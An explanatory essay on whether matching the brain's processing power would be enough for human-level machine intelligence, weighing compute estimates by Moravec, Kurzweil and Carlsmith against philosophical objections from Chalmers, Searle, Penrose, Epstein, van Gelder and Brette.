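# Is human-level processing power enough for human-level intelligence?

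## What the question asks

People often argue that because brains and computers both process information, and computers keep getting faster, a computer will eventually process as much information as a brain and could then be as intelligent as a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts on this reasoning. Philosophers and computer scientists have criticized it on several grounds, but some of their objections don't contradict it, because "enough" and "intelligence" each have more than one meaning in this question.

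### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. What the brain contributes to intelligence is information processing.
3. A computer can do as much information processing as a brain does.
4. So a computer can be as intelligent as a person.

Step 1 rules out a soul, or anything else non-physical, that steers behaviour from outside. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) defends a similar claim in *The Singularity*, an analysis of the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He argues that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception.

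Step 2 is needed because being physical isn't enough. A heart is physical too, but a computer simulation of a heart pumps no blood. For the argument to work, the brain's useful product has to be the processing itself. "Information processing" here means changing internal states that carry information about something, in ways that depend on that information. This is broader than digital computation, so a brain could do it without containing anything like a program. In *Why Think That the Brain Is Not a Computer?*, Miłkowski reviews the popular objections to the claim that the brain processes information and finds that many rest on uncharitable readings of it.

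Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone, because step 3 is about the *amount* of processing, and two machines can do the same amount while doing completely different things with it. Reaching step 4 takes one of two further premises. The modest one is that some program exists that would make the computer's processing as good as the brain's. The ambitious one is that people will find such a program without much extra trouble once the hardware is there. In much of the debate, one side defends the modest premise while the other attacks the ambitious one.

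### Measuring processing power

Processing power is the number of elementary operations a system can carry out per second, whatever it uses them for. For computers, it is usually measured in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives figures of up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a $10,000 graphics chip of the time and roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars. A computer also needs memory and a fast enough connection to it, but people usually count arithmetic speed.

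Brains don't do arithmetic on stored numbers, so comparing their processing power with a computer's requires a conversion. Nerve cells signal to each other with electrical pulses, called spikes. A spike travels along a cell's output fibre to its junctions with other cells, called synapses, where it typically triggers the release of chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The popular conversion counts each spike crossing a synapse as an operation. If each synapse handles one spike a second, the brain performs at least a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, according to Scientific American. This estimate depends on the assumption that spikes crossing synapses are the brain's computational output, which is a claim about how brains work, not a measurement.

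*Beyond AI*, a 2007 book, gives three estimates of "human-equivalent processing power". The Foresight Institute, a think tank for future technologies, published a long extract from it two years later. The first estimate, which the book calls the Kurzweil level, starts from up to 10¹¹ neurons with up to 10⁴ connections each, firing up to 100 times a second. That makes 10¹⁷ operations a second, which the book reduces to 10¹⁶ because no brain runs at full capacity all the time. The Moravec level is about 3 × 10¹³. The Minsky level is 10¹¹, the speed of a top-end desktop computer at the time, because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky kept insisting that existing machines were already adequate. The highest estimate is 100,000 times the lowest.

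The word "equivalent" is part of the trouble. Carlsmith compares it to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, when that bridge is the only one across a river. There's no answer until the person asking explains what they want to know. A better question is how many bricks would be *enough* to build a bridge that does the same job. The steel bridge provides limited evidence about that. Even if 100,000 bricks would be enough, a better design might need only 10,000. Carlsmith's own estimate is also about what would be enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

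### Two senses of "enough"

Chess shows how much that condition matters. In an online experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 14, one of the strongest modern chess programs, won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, with both running on the same modern computer. Rebel was strong too. Its rating was about 2415 on a 1990s machine, and Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2400 as the requirement for the title of International Master, one rank below grandmaster.

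WorstFish, a bot on the chess site Lichess, uses Stockfish 14 to look for the worst legal move and then plays it. The processor does as much computation as it would for a champion-level program, and much of it is the same, but WorstFish uses the results to pick the worst move instead of the best.

Processing capacity is therefore different from intelligence. Chalmers defines speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that gets faster without changing in any other relevant way has not become more intelligent. But saying that a computer has enough processing power could still mean two different things.

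Human-level processing power might be enough *to run* a human-level mind, meaning that the machine could host one if it had the right program. Or it might be enough *to bring about* a human-level mind, meaning that having the hardware leads to one with ordinary further effort. Carlsmith's estimate concerns only the former, and he warns that creating or training such a system is a substantial further challenge. In his full report, published by Open Philanthropy, he assumes that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle perform any cognitive task a brain can, and estimates how powerful they would need to be. He therefore assumes the point disputed by anyone who rejects the argument at step 1 or 2.

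*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the research group AI Impacts, defines hardware as "human-level" when it performs as many computations as a brain at no greater cost, and software as "human-level" when it uses hardware as efficiently as a brain does. Having both gives human-level AI. But a better program could make do with weaker hardware, and a wasteful one would need more, so the processing power a machine needs to be as capable as a person depends on its program.

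People who agree about hardware can end up arguing because they mix up the two senses of "enough". In 2009 the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking attacked a talk by Chalmers about superintelligent machines. Its author accepted that intelligence comes from a physical brain, but argued that the problem could not be computing power or speed, because engineers had already built machines that were far faster than the human mind and nowhere near intelligent. Chalmers agreed on this point, writing in his paper a year later that the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is "software, not hardware". The blog's argument also depends on which estimate of the brain's processing power one accepts. *Beyond AI* expected the fastest supercomputer then planned to reach 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is above the Moravec level but below the Kurzweil one. If the machines of 2009 really were fast enough, that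 would count against "enough to bring about" but not against "enough to run", since nobody had tried the right program on them.

Machine learning complicates the division between hardware and program, because training (adjusting a system on examples or practice until it performs well) uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would have known how to write. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games. With training, more processing power can replace some of the programming work. The relevant quantity is then training compute, the total number of FLOP used to produce the system, which can be enormous even if the finished system needs little compute to run. People who emphasize hardware therefore have a much better reply to the objection that software is also needed than they would if programmers had to write every line. It's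 still an open question how much of the objection this answers, since training also needs data and a method that works.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

There is also the matter of what the processing power is supposed to be enough *for*.

In one sense, human-level intelligence means being able to do what people can do. Minsky defined AI this way in 1968, as machines performing tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Chalmers deliberately adopts this reading, which considers only results, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever was going on inside it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI already has human-level intelligence in this sense. They weigh increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, current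 language models meet the two lower tiers. The first covers ordinary conversation and literacy, and the second covers expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads. Chen, Belkin and colleagues don't require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans reach.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that computers can be intelligent in this sense. They hold that human minds have abilities no computer program can match, so on their view the shortfall should eventually show up in performance.

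Intelligence can also mean the ability to learn new skills from little experience. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that performance is the wrong measure, because a developer can give a program almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays excellent chess, we can safely infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person had to use general abilities to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may reflect the intelligence of the researchers who made it.

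Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows or can do before it starts), its experience (how much practice it gets), and how hard it is to generalize from that practice to the situations in the test. If two systems have similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In his formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which then responds to new situations on its own. For a neural network that plays a game, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the finished network is the skill program it produces.

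This matters for the argument from processing power. More hardware lets a developer train on more data, which may raise skill a great deal while leaving intelligence, by Chollet's definition, where it was. So one can accept that capability follows computing power and still deny that intelligence does. The claim that nobody can model human flexibility belongs mainly here too. Its defenders can admit that machines do superbly on what they have practised, and expect them to fail when the world presents something that the practice didn't cover. (If they're right, there will also be things people can do that machines can't, so the denial spills over into performance.)

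Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. It appeals partly because it fits how people talk about children. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people more often call children gifted for learning quickly than for knowing many facts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet it trivially, while one based on learning efficiency can become so tied to a particular kind of abstract puzzle that it measures talent for those puzzles.

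The question may also be about understanding. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, separates doing, which is a capacity anyone can observe, from thinking, which is an internal state. The objections of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block concern understanding. Both can accept that a computer reproduces everything a person says and does, and still hold that it might understand none of it. No performance test, however hard, will change the mind of someone who holds this view. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces many disputes over whether AI systems understand more to different assumptions about what understanding requires than to disagreement over evidence. It leaves open whether a machine's understanding would have to resemble a human's.

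### Who rejects which step

With the steps and the senses separated, the main positions are easier to place:

- Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever material does it. They can accept all four steps, with "enough" meaning enough to run.
- Moravec and Kurzweil accept the four steps and lean towards the ambitious premise as well, that intelligence arrives more or less when the hardware does. Both recognize that software is needed, as Carlsmith notes, and bring further arguments to cover it.
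- Chalmers thinks the program is the hard part. He rejects only the ambitious premise. Minsky's view pushes the same way, because if a desktop computer from 2007 was already adequate, then all that was missing was the program. The author of Rationally Speaking also rejects the ambitious premise, on the ground that very fast machines had not turned out to be intelligent. Ruling out speed as the problem isn't the same as blaming the program, though, so this leaves open what the author would make of the modest premise.
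- Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, gives a reason to doubt step 2. Built In's *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* (2023) puts it like this: planets orbit stars without computing a differential equation, so perhaps brains produce intelligent behaviour without computing it either. In that case the existence of brains is no guide to how hard intelligence is to compute. (The article's author ends up unconvinced.)
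- Penrose keeps step 1 and rejects step 3. He thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, so that more FLOP/s would not help. Lucas reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics. Dualists who think that something non-physical steers the brain reject step 1.
- Searle and Block can grant that a computer might emulate a whole brain. They refuse the move to step 4 if "intelligent" is supposed to include understanding.

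Chalmers replies to both Dreyfus and Penrose that if the brain works by some unusual physical process, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same process. This reply works fairly well against Dreyfus, because the processes he allows for may be like those in neural networks, which run on ordinary computers. It also preserves the possibility of an artificial mind if Penrose is right, but it gives up step 3, because the device would no longer be a computer in the usual sense and its FLOP/s would be irrelevant.

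## The case that minds are what brains do

The functionalist case for the argument from processing power combines three claims: the mind depends on the brain, what matters about the brain is how it functions and not what it is made of, and this functioning is a kind of computation. None of these claims entails the next, though Minsky's remark in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "minds are simply what brains do" can seem to make all three.

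### From brain to function to computation

Most of the evidence that the mind depends on the brain comes from cases where something interferes with the brain. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed part of the temporal lobe on each side of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison could still hold a conversation and reason about as well as before, but he couldn't form lasting memories of new facts or events. He could still learn some skills, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. Drugs also affect the mind, but temporarily. A general anaesthetic acts on nerve cells and makes the patient unconscious until it wears off.

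The effects of brain damage don't quite settle whether the brain produces the mind, because damaging a radio also garbles the music, even though the music comes from somewhere else. William James suggested in the 1890s that the brain might transmit thought instead of producing it. The usual answer is the causal closure of physics, the principle that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A hand moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerve cells fire, and the cells fire because charged particles cross their membranes. If closure holds, no step in this sequence needs a non-physical cause. But closure is a generalization from the success of physics and physiology, and nobody has traced every cause of even one human decision.

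A mind that depends entirely on the brain might still depend on the brain's particular chemistry. In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Hilary Putnam objected in *Psychological Predicates* (1967) that if pain were one specific physical and chemical state, every creature in pain would have to share it, yet an octopus can presumably feel pain with a nervous system very different from a mammal's. He thought it more likely that pain is a functional state, roughly whatever state tends to be caused by injury and makes the creature pull away. Different materials could then realize the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

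Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines more exactly what has to stay the same when the material changes. A system's functional organization consists of its components, the possible states of each component, the rules for how each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs, and the rules that determine the outputs. Nothing else about the components matters, so a silicon system could in principle have the same organization as a brain. Any system has many such organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. A brain can be divided crudely into two hemispheres or much more finely into nerve cells. Chalmers uses whatever level is fine enough to determine how the whole system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of nerve cells is probably fine enough.

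The choice of level also affects Putnam's example. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realizability looks obvious only when people describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. At a matching level of detail, humans and octopuses might share both mental and brain states or differ in both. An octopus also thinks with nerve cells, so it's weak evidence about silicon. Cochlear implants are somewhat better evidence. An implant sends electrical pulses from a microphone and processor into the auditory nerve, and many deaf people learn to understand speech this way, so the nerve cells further along can evidently use pulses that no living ear produced. But an implant replaces only a small part at the edge of the system.

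Functionalism doesn't imply that the mind is computation, either. An artificial heart does a heart's job in metal and plastic, so the job is multiply realizable, but it still isn't a job for a computer. People may treat functionalism and computation as a package because Putnam's early version described the mind as an abstract computing machine. Combining them is a further commitment, which philosophers call computational functionalism. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe it as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. (They are writing about consciousness, which they consider separable from intelligence in principle.)

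The best reason for treating the brain differently from the heart is that the brain mostly sends the rest of the body signals. A muscle responds to the spikes that reach it, however they were produced. The brain also controls the release of hormones, but a device could release those on instruction. So if a computer could compute and deliver the right signals in time, the body would behave as it would with a brain. Computation could then do the brain's job, which is a weaker claim than that the brain does it by computing.

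### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment is meant to make the change of material easier to accept. In Chalmers's version, a silicon chip replaces a single nerve cell. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates what the cell would have done, and more converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals for the neighbouring cells. A second chip then replaces a neighbouring cell. The two chips can communicate directly, so they no longer need converters between them. This continues until chips have replaced every cell and converters remain only where the system connects to the body.

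The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, for a reason that resembles a proof by induction. If the chip sends out what the cell would have sent, the surrounding cells receive what they would have received anyway, so they carry on as before, and so do the muscles. The same goes for the next replacement and for every one after it. (Nerve cells are noisy, so strictly speaking a chip only has to match the range of things the cell might have done.)

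But the behaviour stays the same because the thought experiment assumes a perfect substitute at every step. Besides passing on spikes, real nerve cells strengthen and weaken synapses, grow new branches, and respond to chemicals that drift through the tissue around them. A substitute would have to do all of this as far as it affects behaviour. If the glial cells that surround and support nerve cells turn out to play a significant role, Chalmers has the procedure replace them too. This keeps the reasoning valid, but it doesn't show that anybody could build the parts. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature that sharply limit which materials can realize the required organization. If only nerve cells and glial cells could do it, multiple realizability would be true in principle but of no use to engineers.

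The thought experiment also doesn't show that the brain computes. Chalmers's chips compute, but any device with the same inputs and outputs would work as well. Nor does the experiment show how much processing is needed, since the reasoning is equally good whether a chip needs a thousand operations a second to replace a cell or a trillion.

Chalmers argues that the person's experience survives along with the behaviour. If the all-silicon system experienced nothing, experience would have to either vanish suddenly when a single cell was replaced or fade gradually over the series. Sudden disappearance would need a discontinuity that no known fundamental law contains. Gradual fading would produce someone halfway along who sits at a basketball game exclaiming about the bright red uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. He would be rational and attentive but wrong about everything he was experiencing.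 Chalmers finds this very implausible, though he grants that it's logically possible and doesn't claim a proof. If intelligence means being able to do what people can do, the argument from processing power doesn't need this step. The step matters to those who think that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires experience.

### Chalmers's emulation and evolutionary arguments

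The replacement story shows what would follow if somebody had the right chips. Chalmers's 2010 paper goes further and argues that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will actually exist. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless a "defeater", such as a disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention, stops people from using a capacity they have. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries.

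Chalmers draws on biology and physics to support the premise that the brain is a machine. The premise would be false if something non-physical substantially affected brain processes and could not be emulated or created artificially. Although Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, he sees little evidence for such an influence, but he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. He also sees little reason to think that an emulation couldn't reproduce the role of consciousness, even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour.

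The premise about capacity carries most of the weight. Chalmers derives it from two claims: that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating these processes closely enough will emulate any machine. He also points to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems, with no apparent limit. The progress is at best suggestive. The derivation is stronger but concerns what is possible in principle, and a simulation of every particle in a brain could be possible in principle and still out of reach for centuries. (How far actual emulations have got is a separate, empirical matter.)

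The last premise is nearly true by definition. Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean simulating a system's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of its behaviour. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system that behaves approximately like an intelligent person counts as intelligent. The argument gives Searle and Block no reason to accept that standard.

His second argument, from evolution, doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can produce it too. Evolution works without foresight, so designers who have some should in principle be much faster. Similarly, birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft.

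One can object that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. In response, Chalmers adds to both premises the condition that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This strengthens the inference from evolution to human designers, but anyone who thinks evolution needed that much luck will deny that it met the condition. Luck is hard to rule out because anyone who raises the question will be on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it failed to evolve on almost every other planet with life. The evolution of intelligence here is therefore good evidence that matter can be intelligent, but much weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. So the argument gives more support to the claim that human-level processing power is enough to run human-level intelligence than to the claim that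 it is enough to bring it about.

### The physical Church-Turing thesis

Chalmers's claim that a simulation can follow any microphysical process is a version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical system. This conjecture differs from the thesis that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s, though people sometimes cite it as if Church and Turing had established it.

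Church and Turing wanted to know which mathematical problems a person could solve by following fixed rules, with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. Long division is one such procedure. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of instructions, and proposed that it could carry out any such procedure. Church proposed an equivalent definition in a formal language. Their thesis can't be proved in the ordinary way, since "a procedure that a person could follow" is an informal idea. But mathematicians have good grounds for accepting it, because very different attempts to define such procedures all cover exactly the same problems.

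Whether a Turing machine could predict the behaviour of a brain, a storm or a star depends on the laws of physics, not on what a clerk can calculate by following instructions. In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, separated the claim about machines from the claim about human calculation. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, two critics of AI, deny that this principle lets anyone emulate a human mind.

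The physical thesis remains a conjecture because nobody has a complete theory of physics from which to derive it, and known equations give some grounds for caution. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard wave equation has solutions that no computer can compute, even from starting conditions that a computer can describe. Those starting conditions are peculiar, and there is no evidence that they ever arise in nature, let alone in brains. Still, the example shows that a well-behaved law can have uncomputable results. If Penrose is right that the brain uses non-computable physics, the physical thesis is false, but Church's and Turing's own thesis is unaffected.

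A more ordinary concern is that physical quantities may vary continuously, while a digital computer stores only so many digits. In a chaotic system, small rounding errors grow quickly, so the simulation soon diverges from the original. This is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, although the simulated weather still looks realistic. An emulated brain may need only that kind of realism to be intelligent. An emulated mathematician doesn't need to have the same thoughts the original would have had, as long as her thoughts are equally good. Chalmers's definition requires only approximate patterns of behaviour, and brains are noisy, so even the original wouldn't repeat itself exactly.

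The time and memory a simulation needs are a bigger problem for the argument from processing power. The physical thesis puts no limit on either. The best general methods for exactly simulating interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer need resources that grow exponentially with the number of particles, and a brain has a great many. If emulating a brain meant simulating all of them, a computer with the brain's processing power, on any of the usual estimates, would be far too weak even if the thesis were true.

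### The empty brain

Some critics think the debate about simulation rests on a false premise, that the brain processes information. In *The empty brain*, a widely read 2016 essay, the psychologist Robert Epstein argues that people are not born with things such as information, rules, representations, algorithms and memories, and never develop them. He writes that computers store and retrieve patterns of symbols, but organisms never do. He thinks the computer is the latest metaphor for the brain drawn from the technology of the day, after hydraulics, clockwork and the telegraph, and that it will be abandoned as they were.

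Epstein's main demonstration is a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill from memory as accurately as possible, then draws another with a real bill in view. The first drawing is always much worse, even though the student has seen dollar bills thousands of times. Epstein concludes that the brain stores no representation of the bill. In his view, seeing bills has only changed the student in a way that lets her partly relive the experience.

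Epstein's conclusion is strange, since a poor drawing is also what one would expect from a stored record that leaves out most of the detail. *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), a blog post written in reply, notes that its author can make a reasonable drawing of a dollar bill but not of fletcherite (a rare mineral), and asks how this could be if his memory contained no information about the bill. The post also points out that calling the brain a computer doesn't require each memory to sit in a single nerve cell, an idea Epstein ridicules. Epstein has argued only against a stored copy of the bill. By his own account, looking at dollar bills changes a brain so that it can later guide a hand in drawing one, which means the brain has an internal state that carries information about dollar bills.

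He also says the metaphor rests on a faulty syllogism: computers can behave intelligently, computers are information processors, so anything that behaves intelligently is an information processor. The syllogism is invalid, but the argument from processing power doesn't depend on it. That argument starts with what brains do, and it would be no weaker if nobody had yet built a computer.

Epstein's best example is catching a fly ball in baseball. Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed in 1995 that a fielder keeps moving so that the ball appears to follow a straight line against the background, rather than estimating the force and angle of the hit, modeling the ball's path and running to where it will land. Epstein calls the fielder's method "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". It needs no internal model, but the fielder still has to register how the ball is drifting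 from the line and turn that into leg movements, which is processing information in the broad sense used so far. The example is better evidence that a brain may need much less processing than an engineer would first guess.

(Epstein later proposed a theory of his own. According to AIBRT, his research institute, it treats the brain as a transducer, a device that converts signals from one form into another.)

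### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder had made a more careful case in 1995, using the example of James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine turning at a steady speed as the steam pressure and workload change. A device could do this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the throttle valve, and moving it. Watt's governor instead uses a spindle that turns with the engine and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

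The arm angle and the engine speed depend on each other at every moment. A pair of linked differential equations describes this well, and it's hard to find a sequence of steps in the process, or a point where an input stops and an output starts. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like the governor than like the step-by-step calculation. He took computation to be the manipulation of symbolic representations according to rules, and he saw no representations in the governor, so he concluded that "it cannot be computational" (quoted in Murphy 2015).

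Bechtel replied that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of the arms stands for the speed of the engine and the valve responds to it as such. Others have questioned the choice between the dynamical and computational pictures. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, argues that a full account of cognition will need ideas from both, and that the interesting problem is how information-processing structures emerge in a complex dynamical system. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks van Gelder's followers rely too much on intuitions about simple systems like the governor. He suggests comparing cognition with the MONIAC, a computer that modelled a national economy with flowing water and worked continuously, much as the governor does.

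An ordinary digital computer can do the governor's job. Electronic engine controllers measure the speed, work out a correction and move the throttle, which is more or less the procedure that van Gelder contrasted with Watt's. So even if he was right that brains work like governors, computers might still be able to do what brains do. But an electronic controller has to finish its calculation before the engine changes speed again, and a computer standing in for a brain would likewise have to keep up with the body and the world.

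### Brette and the word "computer"

In *Brains as Computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022) defines a computer as something programmable, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that specifies in advance what the system will do. Anyone who calls the brain a computer therefore has to say what its programs are and who changes them. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, a dualist, thought that the mind programs the brain. Those who aren't dualists usually say that evolution programs the brain or that the brain programs itself. But evolution has no goal, and a brain learns through particular processes that can't produce just any behaviour; as Brette points out, a cat can't program itself to play chess.

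He also denies that everything that follows laws is an algorithm, which is a finite set of elementary operations done in a certain order. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard description of how a nerve cell produces a spike, consists of laws relating physical quantities such as the voltage across the cell's membrane. A computer can calculate the voltage step by step, but the cell doesn't take those steps.

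This was partly an answer to the AI researchers Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who had argued the same year that the dispute is mainly about what the word "computer" means. Many people outside computer science use it for a machine that passively takes inputs and works through stored instructions one at a time. Brains don't fit that description, because they do enormous numbers of things in parallel and constantly act on the world that supplies their inputs. Computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function. Richards and Lillicrap argue that brains qualify in this sense because networks of nerve cells can in theory do whatever artificial neural networks can. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can also work through any program.

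Brette thinks that "in theory" hides the problem. A large enough pile of electronic components could also compute any function if someone wired it correctly, but nobody calls the pile a computer. This is a good reply to the point about neural networks, but it works less well against the person with the pencil, who can take instructions and carry them out. In 2022 Brette allowed that educated people might be computers in this "trivial" sense, while their brains were not. He has since hardened his position. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, he writes that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer. In the abstract of a talk, *Brains beyond computers* (2026), he adds information and prediction to the concepts he considers poorly suited to biology.

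Richards and Lillicrap seem right that much of the dispute is about what words mean. *The brain-computer analogy*, a review of twelve articles, finds that all their authors treat semantics as a crucial concern. More importantly, the argument from processing power doesn't depend on which side is right. It requires that a computer can do what a brain does, but not that a brain can do everything a computer does. Brette himself says that an algorithm can simulate the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

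Brette does raise a problem for counts of the brain's operations per second, though, because they assume that the brain has elementary operations to count. If he is right that nobody has found any, only estimates like Carlsmith's, of how much processing power a computer would need to match the brain, make literal sense.

### What kind of information processing?

In 2011, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino drew distinctions that make it easier to see how much the critics are denying. They first separate three things that people call information. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, information measures how much a signal narrows down the possibilities, whatever the signal is about. Natural information depends on reliable connections in the world, as when smoke carries information about fire. Non-natural information is the kind carried by sentences, which, unlike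 smoke, can be false.

They also distinguish kinds of computation. Digital computation manipulates strings of discrete symbols according to rules. Analog computation works on continuous quantities, as the MONIAC does with water. Both belong to a broader category, generic computation, which covers any process that transforms states by a rule one can state without mentioning the material that carries it out. (The boundary isn't easy to draw. If the definition is loose, too many things compute, and Searle goes further and claims that computation exists only in the eye of an observer.)

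Given these distinctions, it's very hard to deny that brains process natural information. Some cells in the visual cortex fire most when an edge at a particular angle appears in one part of the visual field, and damage to the visual cortex damages sight. Epstein's examples of information processing are bytes, memory registers and stored programs, which are all digital. He could be right that brains contain none of these but wrong that they process no information. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) observes that genomes and immune systems also seem to process it. If so, the claim that brains process information is easy to defend partly because it's modest, and it can't by itself explain why brains are intelligent and immune systems aren't.

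Brette's objection is harder to answer this way. He questions whether the brain divides neatly into a part that encodes information and one that decodes it. An experimenter may be able to tell from a pattern of spikes where a sound came from, but that doesn't show that the rest of the brain decodes the location from it. Brette accepts that people can locate sounds, but he questions whether "computation" explains how they do it or only redescribes the fact that they can.

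### The premise the argument needs

The second step of the argument was that the brain's contribution to intelligence is information processing. This doesn't require the brain to be a programmable machine or to run an algorithm. If it did, Brette would have a strong case against it. If intelligence means being able to do what people can do, it would be enough if a computer could reproduce, accurately and quickly enough, how the signals leaving the brain depend on the signals reaching it and on what has happened to it before. A brain that worked like a governor could meet this condition, and so could one with no symbols or stored copies in it. People who think intelligence requires understanding need a stronger premise, that reproducing the brain's internal organization would also reproduce the understanding.

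The condition is also stronger than AI in general requires, because a machine might match people's abilities without working like a brain, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. But an argument based on the brain's processing power depends on how much of the brain's detail matters. If only spikes and synapses matter, as the popular conversion assumes, then a figure like 10¹⁵ operations a second might be about right. If intelligence also depends on the chemistry inside each cell in ways that can't be simplified, a computer could still emulate a brain in principle, but it would need far more processing power than is usually estimated.

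## The case that enough hardware brings intelligence with it

Moravec wrote in the book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998) that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." On this view, people will find the right programs fairly soon after they can afford fast enough computers, and not much before. Anyone who defends this view has to estimate how fast is fast enough and explain where the programs will come from.

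### Moravec's retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand this part of the brain unusually well, and by the 1990s roboticists had written vision programs that did a similar job.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image, and it handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions for one detection. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked it out:

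1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 million instructions a second

Matching the retina should take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching a whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the "Moravec level" in *Beyond AI*.

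An advantage of this method is that Moravec didn't have to decide what counts as an operation inside a brain. He asked how much computing a program needs to do the same job. His estimate was low, at 1,000 instructions a second for each nerve cell. He admitted that this probably couldn't simulate a real cell. He was assuming very efficient programs that imitate what a group of a thousand cells does together.

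Multiplying by size is harder to defend. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million nerve cells and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by cell count instead of volume would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000, giving a million MIPS for the brain, a hundredth of his estimate. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain is about as easy to imitate as edge detection.

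Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's processing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers took about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched a 3-million-MIPS computer, which has one thirtieth of the power he estimated for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and he took the closeness of the games between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for his estimate.

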